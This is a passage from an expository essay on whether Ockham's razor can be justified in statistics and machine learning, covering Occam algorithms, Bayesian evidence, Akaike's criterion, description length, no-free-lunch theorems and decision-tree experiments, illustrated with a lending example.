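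### Herrmann's reversal and the reply to it

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), challenged the 1987 result by proving a matching theorem for complex rules. An Occam algorithm restricts itself to some number of the shortest rules, and the proof uses only the number of rules, not their length. Herrmann defined an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that restricts itself to the same number of the longest rules, and proved the same kind of guarantee for it. If the first theorem supports preferring simple rules, the second supports preferring complex ones. According to Herrmann, the guarantee depends mostly on an unstated assumption that whichever rules remain after the restriction include one close to the truth.

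Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the two algorithms are not equivalent. If the same rule can be written in endlessly many ways, there is no longest version, so "the longest rules" may not exist. They also argue that an Occam algorithm doesn't need Herrmann's assumption. The true rule takes *s* bits and the algorithm can return rules up to a limit of at least *s* bits, so its restricted class always includes the true rule, while a set of the longest rules usually doesn't.

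One could get the true rule into the reversed class by including every rule of at least *s* bits, but with 20 yes-or-no facts the class would then contain nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 possible rules. By the noise-free limit, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take about 7.3 million cases, although there are only about a million kinds of applicant.

Their second point is stronger than their first. Shalizi doubts the first because the longest rules seem well defined once someone fixes a way of writing rules, and Occam algorithms depend on that choice too. But the second point supports less than it might appear to, because working through any complete list with a first rule will reach the truth eventually, whether or not the list begins with the shortest rules. How soon a search reaches the truth depends on whether the truth is near the start of the list, and the theorem allows for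 this by requiring more cases when *s* is larger.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simpler rules are more credible. They see length as a convenient way to organise a search when one knows little else. They suggest that the references to Ockham in the 1987 article were "decorative prose", never meant as philosophy.

Herrmann's reversal does not affect Sterkenburg's version, because it measures the simplicity of the class, not of the individual rules. By that measure, a class of 1,000 very long rules is as simple as a class of 1,000 short ones, and both have the same guarantee. However, this is not what most people mean by "simple". The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the electrical engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni prefer to describe structural risk minimisation as trading fit against "something else". Sterkenburg thinks low capacity can be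 called simplicity, since a class that fits few patterns is parsimonious in a natural sense. Whichever term is used, the argument does not directly support preferring one fitted model to another.

Shalizi also objects that the razor is about truth, while these theorems are about prediction. The best predictor can be a model that the modeller knows is wrong, as the comparison of two coefficients with ten showed. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth any better than choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest letter *e*'s. Sterkenburg limits the argument to predictive accuracy, so it doesn't answer that question.

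### The objection from decision theory

The argument here uses a precise measure, the VC dimension, and according to Sterkenburg it doesn't assume that the truth is simple. It is therefore little affected by two objections that the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) raise against the razor as a guide to decisions in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They find "simplicity" too vague to use, and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, though they quote Sterkenburg's statement themselves.

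Another of their objections is harder to answer. The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to use criteria such as simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit equally well. Dominitz and Manski point out that he never explained why scientists should choose only one, when they could report what each plausible hypothesis predicts. The finite-class limit applies to every model in the class at once, so it gives no reason to keep only one. If two one-fact rules have training errors of 15% and 15.5% and disagree about an applicant, the data don't settle that case. A loan officer might reasonably ask for more information instead of following the rule that fit slightly better.

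Their main concern is missing data, which more records of the same kind don't fix. Suppose the lender's 1,000 loans went to the 80% of applicants it accepted, and it never saw how the rejected 20% would have behaved. With a million loans, the margin for the one-fact rules would shrink to about 0.2 points, but only for people like those the lender accepted. If a rule is wrong about 15% of accepted applicants, those errors make up 12% of all applicants. The rule could be wrong about none of the rejected applicants or all of them, so its error rate over all applicants could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Choosing a smaller class of models wouldn't narrow that range.

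## Simplicity as an assumption about the world

The guarantees for small classes hold equally well whichever classes the lender lists first, so they give no reason to start with one-fact rules instead of rules about star signs. The obvious reason is that simple relationships are more common than complicated ones, but that is an assumption about the world, and several people have tried to justify the razor without it.

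### A fair coin against an unknown bias

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Another is that it has some fixed chance of heads, with every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely before the first toss. The second hypothesis has an adjustable number and includes the fair coin as a special case, so its best fit is always at least as good. If 12 tosses come up heads, a 60% chance of heads makes the observed sequence 1.5 times as probable as a fair coin does.

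Bayesian statisticians instead compare hypotheses by their evidence, which is the probability each hypothesis gave to the data in advance, averaged over all the values its adjustable numbers could have taken. Averaged this way, the unknown-bias hypothesis gives every count of heads from 0 to 20 a probability of 1/21. The fair-coin hypothesis puts 74% of its probability on counts from 8 to 12.

| Heads in 20 tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | Evidence |
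|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6% | 4.8% | 3.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 12 | 12.0% | 4.8% | 2.5 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 14 | 3.7% | 4.8% | 1.3 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 15 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 3.2 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% | 50,000 to 1 for the unknown bias |

*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) gives the general reason. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets add up to 1, so a model that can accommodate many of them has to give less to each. The evidence for a model is roughly the probability of the data under its best-fitting parameter values, multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is the range of values still plausible after seeing the data divided by the range allowed before. With 12 heads in 20 flips, the best-fitting bias makes the data 1.5 times as probable as a fair coin does, but the Occam factor is about 0.26, so the evidence favors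 the fair coin by about 2.5 to 1.

The penalty is for vague predictions, and a hypothesis can make vague predictions without having any adjustable numbers. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) compares a fair coin with a two-headed one. Neither hypothesis has anything to adjust, but each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin. Five heads in a row multiply those odds by 32, while a single tail rules out the two-headed coin.

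Choosing by evidence alone can also favor an absurd hypothesis. MacKay's example is the "Sure Thing", the hypothesis that the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be. For 20 tosses, its evidence is about a million times the fair coin's. MacKay answers that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which should start with a tiny probability. If a starting probability equal to the fair coin's were split evenly among the million or so possible Sure Things, the one that came true would end up exactly as probable as the fair coin. So the Bayesian razor still needs sensible starting probabilities.

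### What the flexible hypothesis allowed beforehand

The result also depends on the prior for the adjustable number. If the unknown bias could only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, 12 heads would favour the fair coin by 1.03 to 1, and 15 heads would favour the coin of unknown bias by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1.

*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) shows the same effect with two laws for a falling object. One makes the distance fallen a quadratic function of time, and the other adds a cubic term. With a wide prior on the cubic term (a standard deviation of 50 m/s³), four measurements favour the quadratic law by about 120 to 1. With a prior much narrower than 1 m/s³, they favour neither law, although applying Ockham's razor would still remove the cubic term. The right width depends on what the term represents, such as a drift in the gravitational constant, which would have to be tiny, or the fluttering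 of a sheet of paper, which could be large.

Fowlie splits the 120 into one factor per measurement: 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2. Each factor compares how well the two laws predicted that measurement from the earlier ones. The evidence therefore includes early predictions, made when the flexible law had little data to go on, so the law it favours doesn't always predict the next measurement better. For example, after 12 heads in 20 tosses, a model with an unknown bias gives the next toss a 59% chance of heads. If the coin's true chance is 60%, that forecast is better than the fair coin's 50%, even though the evidence favours the fair coin. A Bayesian who started with even odds would weight the two forecasts by the evidence and put the chance of heads at 53%.

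Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who began the modern Bayesian discussion of simplicity, first tried to express the preference for simple laws by giving those with fewer adjustable numbers higher starting probabilities. Karl Popper objected that this contradicts the rules of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a line" can't be more probable than "the law is a parabola". The usual repair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only curves whose squared term isn't zero as parabolas. This makes Jeffreys's ranking consistent but doesn't give a reason to believe that simpler laws are more probable.

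### Akaike's estimate of predictive accuracy

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike asked how accurately a fitted model will predict new data, not how probable it is. The Akaike criterion gives each model the score

(log-likelihood − k) / n

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers, *n* is the number of cases, and the log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version gives to the training data. The modeller picks the highest score. Subtracting *k* corrects for overfitting. Fitting *k* numbers raises the log-likelihood on the training data by about *k*/2 on average, compared with the best possible values, and the same estimation errors lower it by about *k*/2 on a new sample of the same size.

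For the coin, an adjustable bias is justified only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. With 12 heads it adds 0.4, so the fair coin is the better choice. With 15 heads it adds 2.6, so the adjustable bias is better.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used the criterion in a 1994 article to explain why simpler theories can give more accurate predictions. On their account, a simple theory has few adjustable numbers, which matters because each one adds another way to fit noise. This doesn't require nature to be simple, but the modeller has to count the adjustable numbers before fitting, since fitting fixes their values.

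The rival Bayesian information criterion subtracts (*k*/2) × ln *n* instead of *k*, so its penalty grows with the sample. Suppose 100 tosses give 60 heads. Estimating the coin's bias instead of assuming the coin is fair raises the log-likelihood by 2.0. That is more than Akaike's penalty of 1 but less than the Bayesian penalty of 2.3, so Akaike's criterion picks the unknown bias and the Bayesian one picks the fair coin. Forster and Sober see no conflict, because Akaike's criterion is meant to find the model that will predict best and the Bayesian one the model most likely to be true. If a coin is exactly fair, Akaike's criterion will pick the unknown bias about 16% of the time however many tosses there are, but with many tosses the estimated bias will be so close to 50% that the predictions hardly suffer. Thomas Kuhn was more pessimistic about such disputes and thought the weight a scientist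 gives to simplicity is a matter of taste.

Akaike's correction is an approximation for large samples. In the earlier example with 30 cases, the formula with two coefficients had a lower out-of-sample error than the true formula with ten, 1.42 against 1.53. Akaike's method adds 2*k*/*n* to the training error, which gives average estimates of 1.37 and 1.33, in the wrong order. With 300 cases its estimates are 1.32 and 1.03, almost exactly right. The method also penalizes the sine formula for only one adjustable number, although that formula can fit anything.

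### Short messages and short programs

Description length measures fit and complexity in the same unit, bits. Suppose the lender wants to send the outcomes of the 1,000 loans to a colleague who already has the four facts about each borrower. The message states a decision tree and then lists the borrowers it gets wrong. If a tree is wrong about a share *e* of them, the list takes about

1,000 × (−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e))

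bits. Stating a question takes 2 bits to name one of the four facts, plus the bits for its cut-off. If the lender rounds income to the nearest thousand pounds, 8 bits cover cut-offs up to £255,000. To the nearest pound, the same range takes 18 bits. The table uses the trees from the earlier example of regularisation and ignores the small cost of describing their layout.

| Questions in the tree | Training error | Bits to list the mistakes | Total at 10 bits a question | Total at 20 bits a question |
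|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 722 | 722 | 722 |
| 1 | 15% | 610 | 620 | 630 |
| 12 | 9% | 436 | 556 | 676 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The lender gets a penalty for tree size without cross-validation, but the choice between the two middle trees depends on how the lender rounds incomes in the message. A careful lender would choose the rounding that makes the whole message shortest, which settles this case, but other choices of encoding are harder to settle.

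The description-length method is closely related to Bayesian evidence. Sending the results of 20 coin tosses takes 20 bits if the sender assumes the coin is fair. If the sender instead gives the number of heads and then identifies the sequence among those with that number, the message takes 18.3 bits for 15 heads and 21.3 bits for 12. The differences from 20 bits, 1.7 and 1.3, are the base-2 logarithms of the Bayesian odds, which are 3.2 to 1 against a fair coin for 15 heads and 2.5 to 1 in favor of one for 12. MacKay saw no advantage in using description length over computing the evidence directly.

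Description length can also account for preferences that counting adjustable numbers can't. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments gave an average ratio of 2.98 dominant plants to 1 recessive, and he took the true ratio to be 3 to 1. Neither ratio has an adjustable number, but 3 is shorter to write than 2.98.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each program gets a starting weight of ½ to the power of its length in bits, so an extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next observation, one multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to the data so far, then averages all the programs' forecasts using the results as weights. No computer can do this exactly, because it involves every possible program. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* illustrates the trade-off between fit and length with six coin tosses, HTTHHT.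 A program that stores this sequence gives it 64 times the probability that a fair-coin program does. But storing it takes six extra bits, which divides the program's weight by 64, so memorising the data gives no advantage.

### Short in which language?

The main objection to all this is the problem with the credit bureau's score, that length depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem famous with the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things afterwards. Something similar works for loans. Let "repault" mean "repay before 2030 and default from then on", and let "defay" mean the reverse. Consider two hypotheses:

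- Careful borrowers always repay.
- Careful borrowers repay until 2030 and default afterwards.

The hypotheses "careful borrowers repay" and "careful borrowers repay until 2030 and default afterwards" fit every loan made so far equally well. The first is shorter in English. But suppose another language has the word "repault" for repaying until 2030 and defaulting afterwards, and "defay" for defaulting until 2030 and repaying afterwards. In that language the second hypothesis is "careful borrowers repault", and the first is "careful borrowers repault until 2030 and defay afterwards". If the extra clause adds 20 bits, an English speaker who weights hypotheses by length will favour the first by about a million to one, and a speaker of the other language will favour the second by the same odds.

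One reply is that anything written in one programming language will run in another if it comes with an interpreter, a program that translates the first language into the second. The choice of language therefore never changes a hypothesis's length by more than the length of an interpreter, and that fixed limit matters less as data accumulate. This is correct, but it doesn't help much with small samples. The outcomes of 1,000 loans contain at most 1,000 bits, while even a compact program for a small neural network can take 20,000. The reply doesn't help at all with the two hypotheses about careful borrowers, which no data from before 2030 can distinguish.

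Yudkowsky's essay suggests another reply, that some descriptions seem short only because people share the words. "Thor was angry" is quicker to say than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulates the equations is much shorter than one that simulates an angry mind. Programming languages remove a lot of this hidden complexity but not all of it, since a speaker of the other language could build one in which "repault" is a basic command.

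Some preference for short hypotheses is unavoidable. There are infinitely many hypotheses but only finitely many of each length, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so very long ones must be improbable on the whole. But the same argument applies to any ordering that puts finitely many hypotheses at each position, including length in a language whose categories have dates in them. The reason to trust English over such a language is that, in people's experience, categories without dates have usually carried over to new cases.

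In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert makes a similar complaint about Bayesian evidence. He says that arguments for a Bayesian razor hide an assumption about which problems are likely, and that one could use the same reasoning to make any method look better than any other by redefining the models.

### No free lunch

Wolpert's complaint rests on theorems that he and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Suppose the lender's four yes-or-no facts determine every outcome, so the true rule is one of the 65,536 possible ones, and the records cover ten of the 16 kinds of applicant. Then 64 rules fit the records perfectly, one for each way of filling in the six missing kinds. Any set of predictions for those six is entirely correct under one of the 64 rules and entirely wrong under another. Averaged over all 64, half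 of the predictions are wrong, whatever method the lender used.

Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996) proved this in general. Averaged equally over all possible relationships between facts and outcomes, every learning method has the same expected error on kinds of case not in the training data. This includes what Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation, which picks the model with the worst cross-validated error. A preference for simple rules also gives no advantage on average, because its losses on complicated relationships cancel its gains on simple ones.

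Weighting all the rules equally is a strong assumption. It is equivalent to deciding the outcome for each kind of applicant by a separate toss of a fair coin, so the ten known kinds give no information about the other six. It also gives the ten rules that use at most one fact a combined probability of 0.015%. Someone who weighted all sequences of 0s and 1s equally would still put the chance of another 1 at one half after seeing a million 1s in a row.

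Wolpert denies endorsing equal weights and uses them as a tool for comparing methods. He adds that showing the world to be uneven doesn't justify any particular method, because it might be uneven in a way that favours anti-cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, they see no reason to accept that some objective distribution generates learning problems, let alone a uniform one, and without a uniform distribution the claim that all methods are equivalent fails. The weaker claim still holds that for any method that uses only data, there is a situation where it does badly and another such method does well.

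They then argue that most standard methods don't work from data alone. Choosing the rule with the lowest training error requires a class of rules, and Bayesian learning requires a prior. The user supplies these from local knowledge, and the method's guarantee is relative to them, as with the capacity-based guarantees of the previous section. Cross-validation does well relative to whichever models the user supplies, so it is better than its opposite in a sense that the theorems don't cover. On this view, the lender needs reasons to think that a few facts about borrowers matter for loans, but doesn't need to believe that the universe is simple. Sober had earlier argued that the legitimacy of parsimony in science likewise depends on the subject and the background assumptions.

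### Are real data simple?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that real problems share a bias towards simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible data sets are incompressible, since at most one in a million random strings can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data sets are much more compressible. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB, but only to 837 MB after the researchers shuffled it randomly.

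Text can be compressible even if no one can predict an outcome from it, so Goldblum and colleagues also compressed the labels that a learner has to predict. A trained classifier gives a short code for the labels, because the sender needs only the compressed network and some corrections. Labels can also compress just because one class is more common. The lender's 1,000 outcomes shrink from 1,000 bits to 722 because 80% of borrowers repaid, even if all four facts are useless. Goldblum and colleagues avoided this by giving every class the same number of cases in their tabular data, and they still saved a great deal on most of those datasets. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still predicted well. Whether neural networks are themselves biased toward simple patterns is a question about models with more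 parameters than data.

Their practical advice is to use one flexible model with a mild preference for simplicity, whatever the sample size. They tested this by combining a small image network with a larger one and penalising reliance on the larger. On CIFAR-100, a fairly small dataset, the small network was 75.2% accurate, the large one 48.1% and the combination 72.0%. On the much bigger ImageNet, the figures were 69.8%, 81.1% and 81.1%. The combination came close to the better network on CIFAR-100 and matched it on ImageNet, without anyone choosing between the two.

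This is good evidence against equal weighting, which hardly anyone believed in, but weaker evidence for the razor, because researchers tend to publish data sets in which they expect a pattern, and the shortest description of a highly compressible data set can still be millions of bits long. Goldblum and colleagues accept that mathematics can't establish facts about all real data sets. Inferring that future problems will be compressible because past ones were is also induction, which David Hume argued nobody can justify without circularity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald avoid relying on one general assumption of this kind, but each local assumption then needs its own defence.

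### Fewest changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends the razor without assuming that simple theories are more probable. Suppose an investigator wants to know how many of the lender's four facts affect default. Enough records will reveal any real effect, but there is no limit to how long a small one can take to show up. Following the razor, the investigator answers with the number of effects found so far. If two facts affect default, the answer changes twice, from zero to one to two.

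An investigator who starts by answering "one" may need more changes. If no effect turns up, this investigator must eventually switch to zero, because otherwise the answer would stay wrong if there were none. The hidden effects can then appear, and the answers run one, zero, one, two, which is three changes. Ockham's policy therefore has the smallest worst-case number of changes among methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually. Oliver Schulte gave an early version of the argument in 1999 for the question of whether some undetected thing exists.

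Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook also titled *Occam's Razor*, calls this nearly the only justification of the razor that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world. But Shalizi is not fully convinced by some of the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" that the theorems need. *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* (Genin and Kelly, 2015) illustrates the difficulty, since it counts free parameters, multiple mechanisms, coincidences and ad hoc hypotheses all as complexity. Noisy data also make changes harder to count, because an apparent effect can be an accident of the sample.

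Simon Fitzpatrick objected in 2013 that reaching the truth in the long run has no obvious bearing on the next experiment, and Kelly and two co-authors continued the debate in 2016. The objection is serious for a lender, because Kelly's argument supports a method for finding the true number of effects, and a model with that many effects doesn't always predict best.

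## Experiments that test Ockham's razor directly

Domingos's second razor is the claim that the simpler of two models with the same training error will probably predict better. Arguments about whether the world is simple don't settle this, but researchers can test it by building models of different sizes that fit the same data equally well and comparing them on new cases. Most have used decision trees, because a tree's size is easy to measure by counting its questions.

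### Every tree that fits the data

A learning program usually returns one tree, whose accuracy depends on how the program searched as well as on the tree's size. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) avoided the effect of the search by building every tree that fits the training data perfectly, except those with pointless questions. Even with a massively parallel computer, they could do this only for tiny problems.

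In their main experiment, each case had five yes-or-no attributes, so there were 32 possible cases. The outcome was positive if three particular attributes were all "yes" or if the other two both were. The smallest tree that represents this rule has eight questions. In each of 100 trials, the researchers drew 20 cases at random, built all the trees that classified them correctly, and measured each tree's error on the other 12 cases.

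The smallest trees were not the most accurate. On average, trees with five questions beat trees with four, and trees with seven beat trees with six. Beyond seven questions, error rose steadily up to 16. The pattern remained when Murphy and Pazzani discarded the 31 trials with unrepresentative training cases, so unlucky samples don't explain it. A better explanation is that the whole rule takes at least eight questions, so any smaller tree must be wrong somewhere. When they trained on 31 of the 32 cases, every tree with fewer than eight questions fit those 31 and therefore misclassified the remaining one.

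The same experiment also gives the razor some support. Over 1,000 trials, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more often the more accurate, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size. The result depended on the size of the smallest tree that fit the training data. When that tree had six questions, a random tree with eight had a 56% chance of being more accurate than one with six and a 21% chance of being equally accurate. When the smallest tree had five questions, no larger size was a better choice, so even a learner that knew the true rule needed eight questions would have done better with five.

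In Murphy and Pazzani's experiments, the smallest decision trees were the most accurate when the true rule used only one attribute or required two to be "yes". *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) reports that Murphy found in 1995 that a preference for small trees worked well when the true rule was simple, and a preference for larger ones worked well when it was complex. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend simpler hypotheses to a learner who knows nothing about the problem, partly because there are so many complex trees to choose from. In their main experiment, an average trial produced about 5,000 trees with 13 questions that fit the training data, and only about 67 of them classified all 12 test cases correctly.

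### When pruning hurts

Schaffer (1993), in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, asked a similar question about pruning, or cutting branches off a finished tree. Pruning usually raises training error, so this experiment tests the policy of giving up some fit for simplicity, not the second razor itself.

Schaffer also used five yes-or-no attributes, but flipped 10% of the outcomes at random to imitate noisy data. Each rule had 25 trials, with 50 training cases per trial. One strategy kept the full-grown tree, while the other used cross-validation to decide how much of it, if any, to cut away. The table covers only the trials in which the two strategies' trees differed in accuracy.

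| True rule | Trials that differed | Pruning won | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute is "yes" | 18 | 18 | 82.4% | 90.0% |
| One attribute is "yes", or two others both are | 17 | 16 | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| An odd number of attributes are "yes" | 5 | 0 | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| The same odd-number rule, with 25% of outcomes flipped | 17 | 0 | 57.5% | 50.6% |

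Under the odd-number rule, knowing four of the attributes doesn't help you predict the outcome. A tree needs 31 questions to represent the rule, and a pruned tree loses most of what it has learned. The full tree beat the pruned one in more trials when there was more noise, even though people often justify pruning as protection against noise. The full tree also won when Schaffer drew rules at random from all the possible ones, most of which are complicated.

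Schaffer compares pruning to a rule for guessing an unfair coin's next toss that predicts heads whenever at least a third of the practice tosses were heads. The rule does well if most coins favour heads and badly otherwise, whereas doubling the number of practice tosses helps with any coin. Whether pruning helps likewise depends on the problems.

A defender can reply that real problems rarely resemble the odd-number rule, and Schaffer accepts that pruning has often worked in practice. If so, the evidence for pruning is evidence about those real problems. In *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, Schaffer found that whether pruning raises or lowers accuracy depends partly on the amount of data relative to the complexity of the true relationship, and illustrated this with real and artificial datasets. Wolpert's *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (1993)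 proved Schaffer's general claims but advised caution in interpreting some of the experiments.

### Extra branches that leave the fit unchanged

Webb's experiment is closer to the second razor. It enlarges a tree without changing its prediction for a single training case, so the two trees have the same training error by construction. The procedure starts from a tree grown by C4.5 and treats each leaf (an end point, where the tree makes a prediction) as follows:

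1. For each numerical attribute, find values that could lead a new case to this leaf but lie beyond those of every training case in it. These values form an empty region.
2. Go back to each earlier question on the path to the leaf. Among the training cases that reached that question, take those whose values of the attribute fall in the same range as the empty region.
3. Score each outcome by (*P* + 1)/(*T* + 2), where *T* is the number of those cases and *P* is the number with that outcome.
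4. Score the leaf's own prediction in the same way, using the training cases in the leaf.
5. If the best score from step 3 is higher than the leaf's and belongs to a different outcome, add a question that separates the empty region and predicts that outcome there. Each leaf gets at most one new question.

Suppose the lender has records of ten borrowers. The three with debts of up to £5,000 repaid and the seven with larger debts defaulted, so the tree tests only debt. Five of the seven defaulters had also missed more than five payments, and none of the other borrowers had. A new applicant has a small debt and six missed payments. The original tree predicts "repay" based on three borrowers, which scores 4/5, or 0.80. The five defaulters who missed more than five payments give "default" a score of 6/7, or 0.86. Webb's procedure therefore adds a test of missed payments for people with small debts,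 and predicts "default" for this applicant. The predictions for the ten past borrowers stay the same.

Webb justified the extra branches by assuming that similar cases tend to have the same outcome. A method that minimises description length would never add them, because each one lengthens the description without correcting any mistakes in the training data.

Webb tested the procedure on 13 public datasets, with 100 random splits of each, starting from both unpruned and pruned trees. The enlarged trees were significantly more accurate in 15 of the 26 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two, both on the hypothyroid data. They typically had about 50% more nodes (questions and leaves combined). The table shows some of the results for pruned trees.

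| Dataset | Nodes before | Nodes after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass type | 36.6 | 61.0 | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 112.0 | 163.9 | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Credit rating | 51.2 | 78.4 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Hypothyroid | 23.6 | 37.1 | 99.51% | 99.46% |

The gains are small, averaging about 0.7 percentage points for unpruned trees and 0.4 for pruned ones. The 100 splits of a dataset reuse the same cases, so the significance tests overstate the significance of the differences. But the second razor predicts lower accuracy, and average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets.

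Webb does not recommend complexity for its own sake. On eight of the datasets, enlarging a pruned tree gave better results than enlarging an unpruned one, and Webb later found that pruning and adding branches together worked best in general. The later analysis also found that the original procedure worked mainly by reducing variance, so the bigger trees changed less from one training sample to the next. Defenders of the razor can reply that the bigger trees may be simpler by that standard. Webb argued only against the version of the razor that measures simplicity by counting the parts of a written-out tree.

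Other defenders have kept that measure and looked at more trees. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* (2007), Esmeir and Markovitch argued that earlier experiments covered too few cases to settle the question. Nobody could list every tree that fits a realistic dataset, so they sampled from the fitting trees for many real datasets. Smaller trees tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant on most datasets. This is the strongest experimental support for the second razor.

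This result doesn't contradict Webb's. Most large trees that fit the data contain questions that serve no purpose, so the average large tree tends to predict new cases poorly. In Webb's trees, particular cases in the data supported each extra branch. Size is therefore most useful for choosing among trees that fit when there is no other evidence about which branches to trust.

Researchers could use newer software to repeat the 1994 experiment on a larger scale. In 2022 Rui Xin, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every decision tree whose training error plus a penalty on its number of leaves is close to the lowest possible. It handles real datasets, but the penalty excludes the large trees that a full test of the razor would need.

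### The number of models tried

In a 1999 article, Domingos reviewed experiments like these and concluded that the second razor is false as a universal principle and fails as a practical rule. He argued that the risk of overfitting comes from the number of models a learner tries, and that complexity only appears to be the cause because learners that consider complex models usually try more of them.

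The researcher in the leakage example searched 5,000 irrelevant facts about 50 patients and found one that was right about 38 of them by chance. Suppose a doctor who hasn't seen the records writes down a ten-question tree that is also right about 38. A worthless tree would do that well only once in several thousand attempts, so this one probably has some value. The two models have the same training error, but the ten-question tree is more likely to do well on new patients.

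The same model can therefore deserve different amounts of trust depending on how someone found it, a conclusion that Domingos (2000), in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, calls seemingly paradoxical but correct. The finite-class limit counts every model in the class. Domingos argues that complexity penalties likewise treat the learner as if it had tried them all, and so penalise large classes too heavily. Two methods that estimated error from the steps of the search made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate. *Process-Oriented Estimation of Generalization Error* (1999) gives a simple formula for such estimates. Counting the models tried is still awkward, because a program that chooses questions by their results would have tried different models on a different sample.

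A finished model may not show how much searching went into it. *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles* (Elder, 2003) mentions a model that won a 2001 data-mining contest using only three variables, which its builders had chosen from 140,000 with only about 2,000 cases.

In 2011 Zahálka and Železný tested Domingos's explanation on 30 public datasets, using polynomial formulas as classifiers. The results supported Domingos at the 5% significance level, but the two researchers warned that it is hard to separate a model's complexity from the number of models tried. With four input variables and a constant, a formula has five possible terms, which can form only 32 different sets. Adding squares and pairwise products gives 15 terms and 32,768 sets. A learner that tries thousands of formulas must therefore try some complex ones.

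This overlap also gives defenders of the razor a reason to keep using it. People reading about a published model can count its parts, but they seldom know how many other models its builders discarded. If complex models usually come from longer searches, a model's size is a rough warning that the search was long. The warning fails in cases like the three-variable model, where a long search produced a small model.

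### Combined models

Boosted trees and random forests look like clear counterexamples to the razor, because adding trees makes the model bigger and usually more accurate. In 1997 Robert Schapire, Yoav Freund and two colleagues boosted C4.5 trees to recognise letters of the alphabet. With five trees, the training error was zero and the error on new letters was 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, which together contained more than two million questions, the training error was still zero but the error on new letters was 3.1%. They argued that the extra trees helped by making the vote more decisive. Boosting can still overfit, particularly when many of the training outcomes are wrong.

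Bagging also combines trees, by fitting each to a random resample of the training cases and taking a vote. In a 1997 study, Domingos tested whether bagging succeeds because it approximates the Bayesian method of averaging all models, weighted by their probability, or because it shifts the learner's initial preference towards more suitable models. The experiments contradicted the first explanation and supported the second.

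Elder, who develops data-mining methods, denies that combined models violate the razor. They certainly have more parts. Ten one-question trees about ten different facts can require 1,024 leaves if someone rewrites their sum as a single tree. But Elder thinks complexity should measure how readily a method adapts to noise. The measure, which Jianming Ye introduced in 1998, is called generalised degrees of freedom:

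1. Fit the method to the training data and record its prediction for each case.
2. Add a little random noise to the outcomes, refit the method, and record the predictions again. Repeat this many times.
3. For each case, work out how far its prediction moves for each unit of noise added to its own outcome.
4. Add these figures up over all the cases.

A method that memorises the data has a score equal to the number of cases, because changing any outcome changes its prediction by the same amount. For linear regression, the score is the number of terms in the formula.

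Elder used 100 noisy observations generated from a tree with four splits. Each allowed split added about 3.67 degrees of freedom to a single tree and 3.05 to an average of five bagged trees, so the bagged trees were about a fifth simpler by this measure. When Elder added eight irrelevant variables for the trees to search through, the figures rose to 4.96 and 4.15. The measure therefore reflects some of the effect of searching that Domingos said complexity penalties miss.

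The degrees of freedom also have a direct connection with prediction. For squared error and normally distributed noise with variance *σ*², a standard result is

expected error on new outcomes = expected training error + 2*σ*² × degrees of freedom / *n*

where *n* is the number of cases and the new outcomes are for the same inputs. This is Akaike's correction with degrees of freedom in place of the number of adjustable parameters. In Elder's data *σ*² is 0.25 and *n* is 100, so each degree of freedom adds 0.005 to the expected error. A single tree with about 15 would have an expected error 0.075 above its training error, while a bagged version with about 12 would be 0.06 above.

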